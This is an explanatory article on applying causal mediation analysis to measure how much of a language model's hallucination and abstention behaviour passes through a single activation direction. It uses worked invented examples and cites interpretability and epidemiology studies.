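# Measuring how much of a language model's hallucination behavior runs through one internal direction

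## What it means for one direction to explain hallucination

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false answers, which are called hallucinations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have found that some of the numbers a model computes while answering track whether it has the relevant knowledge. In several models, a single direction in the space of those numbers separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot, and pushing the numbers along that direction changes whether the model answers or declines. These findings alone do not establish how much of the hallucination the direction explains. The tools for measuring that come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen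 intermediate step and the part that does not.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how models tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Two of their questions serve as a running example. "When was the player LeBron James born?" is about one of the most famous basketball players alive. "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" has the same form, but no such player exists. In their study, a model "knows" an entity if it got at least two facts about it right, and doesn't know it if it got every fact wrong. They excluded the cases in between.

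### Hallucination, confabulation and abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition as output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their example fits both definitions. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A lucky guess would fit only the second definition, because it is ungrounded but true. In the broad sense that covers both definitions, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no basis in the training data or the prompt.

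Confabulation is a narrower thing: the model invents an answer it has no knowledge of, where it could have declined. Any birth date for Wilson Brown is a confabulation. A wrong date for LeBron James, from a model that gets the date right in other wordings, is a hallucination of a different sort, and *HACK* (2025) separates the two by whether the model has the knowledge. The vocabulary is not settled. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made the choice of word the title of a paper, *Hallucination or Confabulation?*

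A model abstains when it says "I don't know", or something to that effect, instead of confabulating. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the word more broadly and lists three causes of abstention: an ambiguous question (when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with no hint of which version), a question beyond the model's knowledge (who wrote an invented novel), and a harmful request. Only missing knowledge matters for confabulation. Turning down a harmful request is a different behavior, though many papers call both "refusal" and the two share some internal mechanisms.

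Confabulation therefore involves a choice between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests push models toward answering, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A random birthday guess, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

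The fork is much easier to study causally than truth is, because an experimenter can isolate the cause by swapping one name for another and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. No similar swap works for truth, which depends on the world as well as on the network. Changing a model's internals cannot create a true answer where none exists, as with Wilson Brown's birthday. Correcting an error also requires the right fact to be somewhere in the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports trying to correct hallucinations by pushing seven models along directions that detect them, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single hallucinated answer. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the push changed only one position in one layer, so a better-designed intervention might do more. Still, the result fits the *HACK* experiments, in which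 pushing a model toward truthful answers helped considerably where it had the knowledge and far less where it did not.

The choice between answering and abstaining can also be measured with one number. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) look at the scores a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) just before it begins to reply. They define the commit-abstain margin as the score of the highest-scoring token that would start an answer minus the score of the highest-scoring token that would start an "I don't know". The model leans toward answering when the margin is positive and toward abstaining when it is negative. Across ten models, the sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. However, the margin cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Nguyen and colleagues leave wrong answers to answerable questions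 out of their account.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both take the vector as input and add their output to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues mainly used, each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers. At the end, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary to compute that token's score, or logit, for coming next.

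An activation h is the vector at one layer and one token, and a direction v is a vector of length one in the same space. The product v·h is a number that measures how far h lies along v and does not depend on the rest of h. If v·h is high on the last token of "Wilson Brown" and low on the last token of "LeBron James", v is a candidate for an "unknown entity" direction. The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations over many questions about unknown entities, do the same for known entities, and subtract one average from the other. Itai and colleagues use this method.

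A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from the activations. Trained on enough questions about real and invented players, it would take h as input and predict whether the player in a question is real. The probe does not change the model's computation.

Activation patching does intervene in the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. For example, one could save h at the end of the name in the LeBron James question and paste it in at the end of the name in the Wilson Brown question. If the model now gives a date, something in h affected its answer. But h carries a lot of information, including which player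 it is and when he was born. A projection swap is more selective because it replaces only the number v·h with its value from the other prompt and keeps the rest of h.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, changing h to h + αv. It needs no second prompt, and the experimenter chooses the strength α, which can fall outside the range that occurs in ordinary use. Directional ablation removes the direction, either by subtracting (v·h)v, which makes the reading zero, or by fixing the reading at its average over many prompts.

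### Four questions that pass for one

Suppose a paper reports that a direction "explains" abstention. The claim may rest on any of four measurements, and they can disagree wildly.

Prediction is the easiest to establish. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models math and code questions with no possible answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, alongside matched questions that had one. A single direction, read before the model wrote anything, separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.939. (AUC is the chance that a random impossible question gets a higher reading than a random answerable one; 0.5 is chance level.) The models could still reply that the cotangent is 0, so predicting whether a question is answerable is not the same as predicting what the model will do. Du and Hu also built a direction from behavior, by contrasting impossible questions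 that a model flagged as impossible with those it answered anyway. Its cosine similarity with the first direction averaged only about 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Pushing a model's activations along a direction shows that the network responds to that direction. Ferrando and colleagues used this method to get Gemma 2 2B to abstain on almost every question about unknown entities, but their push was about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself. A response to a push that large gives little evidence of how far the model moves along the direction without intervention. A direction that predicts well also may not steer well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in each model tested, the direction that read a concept best was not the one that steered it best. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026)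 tested seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, and all of them changed the model's outputs, but not as intended.

Removing the direction shows what the model loses without it. This loss can understate the direction's role because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that, in one study, made up about 0.7 of the missing contribution when another component failed, so ablation revealed only the remaining 0.3. The loss can also overstate the direction's role, because ablation deletes everything the direction carries, including whatever the James and Brown prompts have in common. A probe is a poor guide to what removal will do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that a feature's alignment with a probe did not by itself predict the effect of ablating it.

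The remaining question is how much of the effect of not knowing passes through the direction. To measure this, the experimenter asks the model about Wilson Brown but replaces its value along v with the one LeBron James would have produced. The resulting change in behavior is then divided by the whole difference in behavior between the two prompts. Only this comparison yields a mediated fraction, because only its denominator is the total effect to be explained.

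A made-up model shows how much the answers can differ. Its commit-abstain margin is 5 − m − 6u, where m is the reading along the direction and u is 0 for a known player and 1 for an unknown one. Suppose m is 1 for James, who is known, and 3 for Brown, who is unknown. The margin is then 4 for James, so the model answers, and −4 for Brown, so it abstains. Changing the name from James to Brown therefore lowers the margin by 8.

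| Question | What the experimenter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the direction predict? | Reads m on both prompts | Perfect separation, 1 against 3 |
| How far does a push move behavior? | Adds 10 to m on the James prompt | Margin drops from 4 to −6; the model abstains |
| How much does removal cost? | Sets m to 0 on the Brown prompt | Margin rises by 3, to −1; the model still abstains |
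| How much of the effect passes through? | Sets m to 1, its James value, on the Brown prompt | Margin rises by 2, to −2: a quarter of 8 |

A direction that carries only a quarter of the effect can still predict hallucination perfectly and control it completely. If we counted abstentions instead of measuring the margin, removing that direction would appear to change nothing.

### The route through the direction and the routes around it

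In mediation analysis, the exposure is the cause that the experimenter varies, here by replacing a known name with an unknown one. The outcome is the model's behavior, measured by whether it abstains or invents an answer, or more finely by its margin. The mediator is the position along the direction at a stated layer and token. The exposure can affect the outcome through the mediator or directly, where the direct effect includes every route that bypasses the mediator. In the made-up model, the term 6u represents the direct effect.

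Real models have many possible routes that bypass the direction. The name James lets the model retrieve a birth date, and a retrieved date raises the score of an answering token whether or not the model represents the name as familiar. Other directions at the same token may also carry the familiarity information, as may other tokens, or later layers may compute it again. Anything downstream of the direction counts as part of the mediated route. Ferrando and colleagues found that pushing along their directions changed how strongly later attention heads attended to the name, so some of the retrieval may belong to the mediated route. Nguyen and colleagues traced the commit-abstain decision to a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLPs, which is a small share but still many components, so the decision does seem to be spread out.

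A direction is only one possible mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that treats interpretability research as causal mediation analysis, groups studies by the kind of internal unit they use as the mediator. The choice of exposure matters just as much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used steering as the exposure and a shift in the model's confidence as the mediator. It found that 71% of steering's effect ran through confidence, after adjusting for question difficulty. That share could differ if the exposure were an unknown name.

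### What the fraction is good for

A monitor that reads v·h while a model runs only needs that reading to predict hallucination, and it can do so as long as the questions resemble those its builders tuned it on. The prediction can fail when the model changes. If further training removed the 6u term in the made-up model, the margin for Wilson Brown would become 5 − 3 = 2 and the model would start inventing birthdays, but the reading would stay at 3. With a mediated fraction of a quarter, the monitor misses most of what determines the behavior. The reading still marks the player as unknown, even though it only weakly predicts the reply, so a monitor could raise an alarm whenever a confident answer accompanies it. That would suit the models that Du and Hu tested, which registered impossible questions and sometimes answered them anyway.

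For repair, an engineer can use the fraction to estimate roughly how much of the difference between known and unknown names will shift when the reading moves within its natural range. Shifting more than that takes a harder push, which also affects other behavior. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. At first the model answered that it could recall no such character. After they subtracted the direction for refusing *harmful* requests, it named an invented actress. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the two kinds of refusal have overlapping but distinguishable mechanisms, with safety signals carrying over to knowledge-based refusals more strongly than the reverse. The overlap makes it risky to push hard against excessive "I don't know"s, since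 the same push may weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. In the tests reported in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering the other way, toward "unknown", turned uncertain errors into abstentions far more readily than confident errors, which users are least likely to catch.

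## Direct effects, indirect effects and the fraction mediated

In the made-up model, where the margin is 5 − m − 6u, giving the Wilson Brown question LeBron James's reading recovered a quarter of the total effect. The opposite swap, which gives the James question Brown's reading, also recovers a quarter, because the formula only adds its terms. In a real network, components also amplify, suppress and compensate for one another, so the two swaps can give very different fractions.

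### Four runs

The exposure a is a question about an unknown entity, and a′ is the same question about a known one. M(a) is the reading along the direction when the question names the unknown entity, and M(a′) is the reading when it names the known one. The outcome Y depends on both the name and the reading. For example, Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the question names the unknown entity but the experimenter has set the reading to M(a′).

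Two names and two readings make four runs. Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a′, M(a′)) are ordinary runs, in which the experimenter changes nothing inside the model. The mixed runs, Y(a, M(a′)) and Y(a′, M(a)), each need a projection swap. Suppose an experimenter performs all four on many pairs of questions and counts how often the model abstains, with these invented results:

| | Known-name reading, M(a′) | Unknown-name reading, M(a) |
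|---|---|---|
| Known name, a′ | 10% | 30% |
| Unknown name, a | 40% | 80% |

Every effect in mediation analysis is a comparison between cells of this table.

| Effect | Formula | In the example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 80 − 40 = 40 |
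| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Interaction | Total indirect effect − pure indirect effect | 40 − 20 = 20 |

An indirect effect changes the reading and keeps the name, while a direct effect changes the name and keeps the reading. The interaction also equals the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect. The total effect of 70 therefore splits up in three ways:

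- pure direct + total indirect = 30 + 40
- total direct + pure indirect = 50 + 20
- pure direct + pure indirect + interaction = 30 + 20 + 20

The direction mediates 20/70 (29%) of the effect if we use the pure indirect effect, and 40/70 (57%) if we use the total indirect effect. Both figures are correct. They differ by the interaction, which is the 20 points of abstention that arise only when the unknown name and the unknown-name reading are both present. Only the total indirect effect counts those points as mediated. In this example, a paper that reported a "proportion mediated" without saying which effect it used would leave its readers unsure of the figure by a factor of two.

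If the model invents an answer whenever it fails to abstain on an unknown name, the same numbers mean that swapping in the known-name reading raises confabulation from 20% to 60%.

### Where the definitions come from

Epidemiologists have studied direct and indirect effects in people. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) examines how to separate an exposure's indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable, from its direct effect, which does not. It shows that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased estimates. Randomizing the exposure alone is also not enough to separate the two effects, even in a crossover trial, where each participant receives every treatment in turn.

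The mixed outcomes are the hard part to measure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. But the doctor can't learn that amount without first giving the drug. With a language model, the experimenter can repeat the same question with the reading along the direction set to any value, so measuring the mixed outcomes takes only two more runs.

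Pearl gave definitions that work in nonlinear systems. His natural direct and indirect effects are the pure direct and indirect effects in the table. He also proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In the example, the reverse change starts from the unknown name and swaps in the known-name reading, which lowers abstention from 80% to 40%, an effect of −40. Subtracting −40 from the pure direct effect of 30 gives the total effect of 70.

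The total indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped. From the same four runs, an author who treated the *known* name as the exposure would report a pure fraction of 57% and a total fraction of 29%.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later separated the interaction from both kinds of effect, which produces the three-part sum above. By then, people had begun to use the same names for different effects. *A Framework for Mediation Analysis with Massive Data* (Zhang and Li, 2023) uses "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, the opposite of Pearl's usage. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity with the longer names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". In *The Mediation Formula* (2011), Pearl objects to using the shorter name for the total indirect effect.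 He argues that defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect makes the two add up automatically, but the result no longer describes the same change as the total and direct effects do.

Interpretability researchers also use the terms "noising" and "denoising". If the exposed prompt counts as the clean one, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect. A study of hallucination could just as naturally call the known-name prompt clean, which reverses the correspondence. The safest way to tell which effect a study measured is to check which name the question contained and which reading the experimenter put in.

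Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to apply this analysis to language models. They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, with single neurons and attention heads as the mediators. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that", and the exposure replaces "nurse" with "man". Their outcome is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she", which is about 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man". They express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They were surprised to find, in a nonlinear model, that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which means that the interaction was small.

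### What the sign of the interaction means

Suppose a model has two internal signals that it lacks knowledge, one along the direction and one elsewhere in the network. Both turn on for unknown names and stay off for known ones. The model abstains on every unknown name and on no known name, so the total effect of switching from a known name to an unknown one is a 100-percentage-point increase in the abstention rate.

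If either signal alone is enough to make the model abstain, setting the reading back to its known-name value in an unknown-name run has no effect, because the other signal still makes the model abstain. The total indirect effect is therefore 0%. Inserting the unknown-name reading into a known-name run makes the model abstain every time, so the pure indirect effect is 100% and the interaction is −100 points.

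If the model abstains only when both signals are on, the results reverse. Setting the reading back stops the model from abstaining, so the total indirect effect is 100%. Inserting the reading into a known-name run does nothing because the other signal is off, so the pure indirect effect is 0% and the interaction is +100 points. The pure direct effect is also zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of this, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people.

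An experimenter who tried only one kind of swap would seriously misjudge how the components are connected in both cases, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as OR and AND circuits. A negative interaction means that the mediator has less effect when the exposure has also changed the rest of the network, as happens when components are redundant, and a positive interaction means that it has more. These signs assume an outcome that rises with the exposure, such as the abstention rate. They flip for the commit-abstain margin, which falls when the name is unknown.

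In the example with 80% abstention, the interaction is positive because a reading of "unknown" raises abstention by 40 points for an unknown name but only 20 for a known one. One possible reason, which would be worth investigating, is that a birth date retrieved for a known name keeps the model answering even when the reading marks the name as unknown. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) use three hypothetical medical examples to argue that the interaction can be informative in its own right and should not be treated as a statistical nuisance.

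### Interaction inside a transformer

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined how large interactions are in practice. The residual stream makes them hard to avoid. Whatever component an experimenter patches, the stream carries other information past it, and later layers then process the two together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the component its bypass. They prove that noising and denoising measure different quantities, which differ by exactly the interaction between the component and its bypass. (They call the total indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", and note in a footnote that Pearl's usage differs.)

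Their second result says what makes the interaction large. Let z′ be the residual stream in the unexposed run, just after the mediator has added its output. The exposure changes the mediator's contribution by δ_M and the bypass's contribution by δ_B. Let Ψ be the function that later layers compute from the stream to the outcome. The four runs are then Ψ at the four corners of a parallelogram, and the interaction is

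[Ψ(z′ + δ_B + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′)].

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure one. Both measure what the same step, δ_M, does to the outcome, but from different starting points. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes between those points, and change in slope is curvature. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice gives

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

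where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The size of the interaction therefore cannot exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram. It is zero if the exposure leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects simply add. The formula 5 − m − 6u meets the last condition.

Adding a product term makes the two fractions differ. Let the margin be 5 − m − 6u − mu, with readings of 1 for James and 3 for Brown as before. The margin is 4 for James and −7 for Brown, a total effect of −11. Giving James the reading of 3 lowers his margin by 2, while giving Brown the reading of 1 raises his by 4, so the fractions are 18% and 36%. Pearl shows that in models of this form the interaction is the coefficient of the product term times the change in the mediator. Here that is −1 × 2 = −2,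 which equals the difference between the effects of raising the reading from 1 to 3, −4 for Brown and −2 for James.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove their bound for whole attention heads and MLPs, but the argument also applies to a direction. δ_M becomes the change in the reading multiplied by v, and δ_B becomes everything else that the new name changed at that layer. A single direction is a small part of the stream, so δ_M may be short and the interaction small in absolute terms. But a shorter δ_M also shrinks the indirect effects, so the two fractions can still disagree. Their *relative* disagreement depends on δ_B and the curvature. Replacing LeBron James with Wilson Brown changes few words, but it changes which facts the model retrieves, so δ_B could well be large.

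To see how much the choice of effect matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of a model by each indirect effect and computed the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are their results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What changes between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word, from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
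| Indirect object identification | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | The last two digits of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning, which fits their bound. Similar wording evidently doesn't ensure agreement, since the year prompts differ by only two digits. The gender bias result also qualifies the earlier finding of Vig and colleagues, because the ranking of individual heads can depend on which effect the experimenter measures even when the effects nearly add up.

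Indirect object identification shows what lies behind these disagreements. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that has appeared only once. The outcome is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The exposed prompt contains a repeated name and the unexposed prompt has unrelated names with no repetition. Averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts look like this for five heads:

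| Head | Role in earlier research | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Keeps the copying heads off the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
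| Layer 10, head 7 | Writes the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Layer 9, head 9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads. Inserting its output into the prompt without a repetition raises the outcome by 2.575. Removing that output from the prompt *with* a repetition lowers the outcome by only 0.294, about a ninth as much, so the head ranks 12th by total indirect effect. Layer 8, head 6 ranks first by total indirect effect but 133rd by pure indirect effect, because its information about which name to avoid affects the outcome only when other heads can use it. For layer 9, head 6, the two effects have opposite signs.

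Some of the negative interactions reflect backup mechanisms. Earlier researchers found that when they disabled the three main copying heads, other heads took over part of the copying. Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed this for several of those other heads. For example, the total indirect effect of layer 10, head 2 is 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 when the main copying heads are disabled. However, a negative interaction is not enough to identify a backup head, because three of the supposed backups have clearly negative interactions but barely respond when the main copying heads are disabled.

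A positive interaction needs similarly careful interpretation. It fits the AND pattern for layer 5, head 5, but for the head that writes the wrong name, it means only that the head does less harm when the rest of the network has detected the repetition. A positive sign is a reason to investigate further by swapping several components at once.

Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from ordinary computer programs, whose inner workings are known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers, which keep each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A method that recovers the right fraction mediated in these transformers could still fail on a trained model.

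### Why shares need not add up to 100%

Suppose one experiment finds that an "unknown entity" direction carries 57% of the effect of an unknown name, and another finds that a "low confidence" direction carries 60%. Both results can be right, even though the shares sum to 117%. In the OR arrangement, each signal has a pure indirect effect of 100% and a total indirect effect of 0%, so the two signals' pure effects sum to 200% and their total effects sum to 0%. In the AND arrangement, the pure effects sum to 0% and the total effects sum to 200%. Double counting also occurs when two mediators are on the same route. If the effect flows through a direction at layer 10 and then entirely through another at layer 20, each direction carries 100% of it.

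Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that when an experimenter patches two groups of components together, the loss equals the sum of their separate losses plus a cross-interaction term. With more groups, the loss also includes a term for every combination of three or more. Measuring one component at a time reveals none of these terms.

In GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had assigned 26 of the 144 heads to the circuit for indirect object identification. Patching those 26 lowered the outcome by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The circuit's separate loss is 129% of that joint loss and the other heads' is 39%, for a total of 168%. The cross-interaction of −2.52 is the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the two separate losses. The heads outside the circuit raise the outcome when the circuit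 is intact and lower it, toward the wrong name, when the circuit is disabled.

The year task shows the opposite pattern. Disabling the layer 1 MLP lowered the outcome by 0.374, disabling the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and disabling both lowered it by 1.107. The separate losses add up to only 80% of the joint loss because each MLP partly compensates when the other is disabled.

The fraction mediated can fall outside the range from 0% to 100% if the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Pearl mentions a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also reduces the risk of them by preventing pregnancy, which promotes clots. If the direct effect were 3 extra cases and the indirect effect 2 fewer, the total effect would be 1 extra case and the fraction mediated would be −200%. The separate effects are then more informative than any fraction.

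### Holding the reading fixed

Directional ablation sets the reading to the same value on every prompt, whatever the name. The difference that remains between known and unknown names is the controlled direct effect at that value. Written with m* for the fixed reading, it is Y(a, m*) − Y(a′, m*). The proportion eliminated is the share of the total effect that disappears:

(total effect − controlled direct effect) / total effect.

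The controlled direct effect depends on the value of m*. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The untreated patient takes no aspirin, and the drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at that level. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin regardless of treatment, the drug does have a direct effect.

In the invented example, fixing the reading at its known-name value gives abstention rates of 40% for unknown names and 10% for known ones. The controlled direct effect is therefore 30 points, and the proportion eliminated is 57%, the same as the total indirect fraction. Fixing the reading at its unknown-name value gives rates of 80% and 30%, so the proportion eliminated is 29%, the same as the pure indirect fraction. These matches are exact only if all known names share one reading and all unknown names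 share another.

A reading of zero may not fall between the readings for known and unknown names. Suppose setting the reading to zero drops abstention to 15% for unknown names and 5% for known ones. The controlled direct effect is then 10 points and the proportion eliminated is 86%, far above either indirect fraction. An experimenter who ablated the direction only on unknown names would see abstention fall by 65 points and might report 93% as the fraction mediated.

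The excess comes from the reference interaction, one of the four terms in VanderWeele's four-way decomposition. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out these terms: the controlled direct effect, the pure indirect effect, the interaction defined above, and the reference interaction. The reference interaction is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect, here 30 − 10 = 20. The total effect is therefore 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 70. The 20 points of reference interaction come from routes around the direction that need some normal reading to work, even though the unknown name does not act through them by changing the reading. Ablation removes these points, so the proportion eliminated includes them, but they are not part of the mediated effect.

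### Choosing a fraction

Pearl interprets the pure indirect fraction as how far mediation was sufficient for the effect and the total indirect fraction as how far it was necessary. In his invented example, a drug that stimulates an enzyme raises the recovery rate by 46 percentage points. Stimulating the enzyme without giving the drug would raise it by only 3.5 points, about 8% of the drug's effect. But if the drug no longer stimulated the enzyme, its effect would fall by 14 points, or 30%. The 8% is relevant to a company hoping to replace the drug with another enzyme stimulant, and the 30% to one worried about a version of the drug that fails to stimulate the enzyme.

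The corresponding questions for abstention are these:

| Fraction | Invented example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect / total effect | 29% | How much of the effect would the unknown-name reading produce by itself, on a known name? |
| Total indirect effect / total effect | 57% | How much of the effect would disappear if unknown names produced the known-name reading? |
| Proportion eliminated | 86%, with the reading fixed at zero | How much of the difference between known and unknown names would disappear if every prompt had the same reading? |

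For an engineer trying to prevent confabulation, the right choice depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the model makes up a birthday for Wilson Brown because only the reading is wrong, while the rest of the network represents the name as unknown. Correcting the reading should then raise abstention by the total indirect effect, which is 40 points in the example. If the whole network wrongly represents Wilson Brown as a real player, the same correction is closer to inserting an unknown-name reading into a known-name run, and should raise abstention by only about 20 points.

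## What must be assumed, and what a network lets us check

Statisticians studying people have to rely on assumptions to infer the two mixed outcomes from the outcomes they can observe. An experimenter can measure the mixed outcomes directly in a language model, which makes some of these assumptions unnecessary. The remaining assumptions determine whether a fraction reflects knowledge, fame or some other difference between LeBron James and Wilson Brown.

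### The assumptions in a study of people

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, discuss an experiment in which 136 students watched a television report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters suspected that the second version lowered tolerance of the Klan by raising concern about order. They assigned the reports at random but could not assign the students' attitudes, so concern about order and tolerance of the Klan could vary together because of a common cause, which is called confounding. Conservative students, for example, might care more about order and also have more sympathy for the Klan, whichever report they watched.

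Statisticians call an effect identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. The usual assumptions for identifying an indirect effect are below. C stands for the background facts the researcher has measured and adjusts for, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | In the news experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured exposure–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | Nothing unmeasured affects both the report a student sees and the student's tolerance |
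| No unmeasured exposure–mediator confounding | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | Nothing unmeasured affects both the report and concern for order |
| No unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A and C | Nothing unmeasured affects both concern for order and tolerance |
| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), given C | Tolerance after one report, at a fixed level of concern, is unrelated to the concern that the other report would have produced |
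| Consistency | Y = Y(a, m) when A = a and M = m | A level of concern has the same effect however it comes about |
| Overlap | P(M = m given A = a and C) > 0 | Every relevant level of concern occurs after both reports |

Zhang and Li take the four independence conditions from work by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt. Randomizing the exposure satisfies the exposure–outcome and exposure–mediator conditions. According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, estimating the total effect requires only the exposure–outcome condition, while estimating a controlled direct effect also requires the mediator–outcome condition.

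When all the assumptions hold, the missing outcome is a weighted average of observable ones. Leaving out C,

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y given A = a, M = m] × P(M = m given A = a′).

Imai and colleagues prove a version of this result from a two-part assumption called sequential ignorability. They stress that even a randomized experiment cannot test that assumption directly.

### The cross-world assumption

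Cross-world independence is the most disputed assumption because it links what happens under one exposure to what would have happened under the other. Researchers often paraphrase it as no intermediate confounding, meaning that the exposure changes nothing that affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* acknowledges that its data fail this condition. The exposure is bystander CPR, and the mediator is the return of circulation before the patient reaches hospital. The patient's initial heart rhythm could affect both the return of circulation and the outcome, but emergency crews record it after compressions have begun, so the compressions may already have changed it.

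Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that the paraphrase doesn't cover every case. They imagine a study of how far knee replacement improves quality of life by making patients walk faster. A gene slows walking by damaging natural knees. Surgery removes that effect, but the gene also causes scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Walking speed *without* surgery and quality of life *with* surgery therefore share a cause, so cross-world independence fails, even though nothing confounds walking speed and quality of life among patients who have the surgery or among those who don't.

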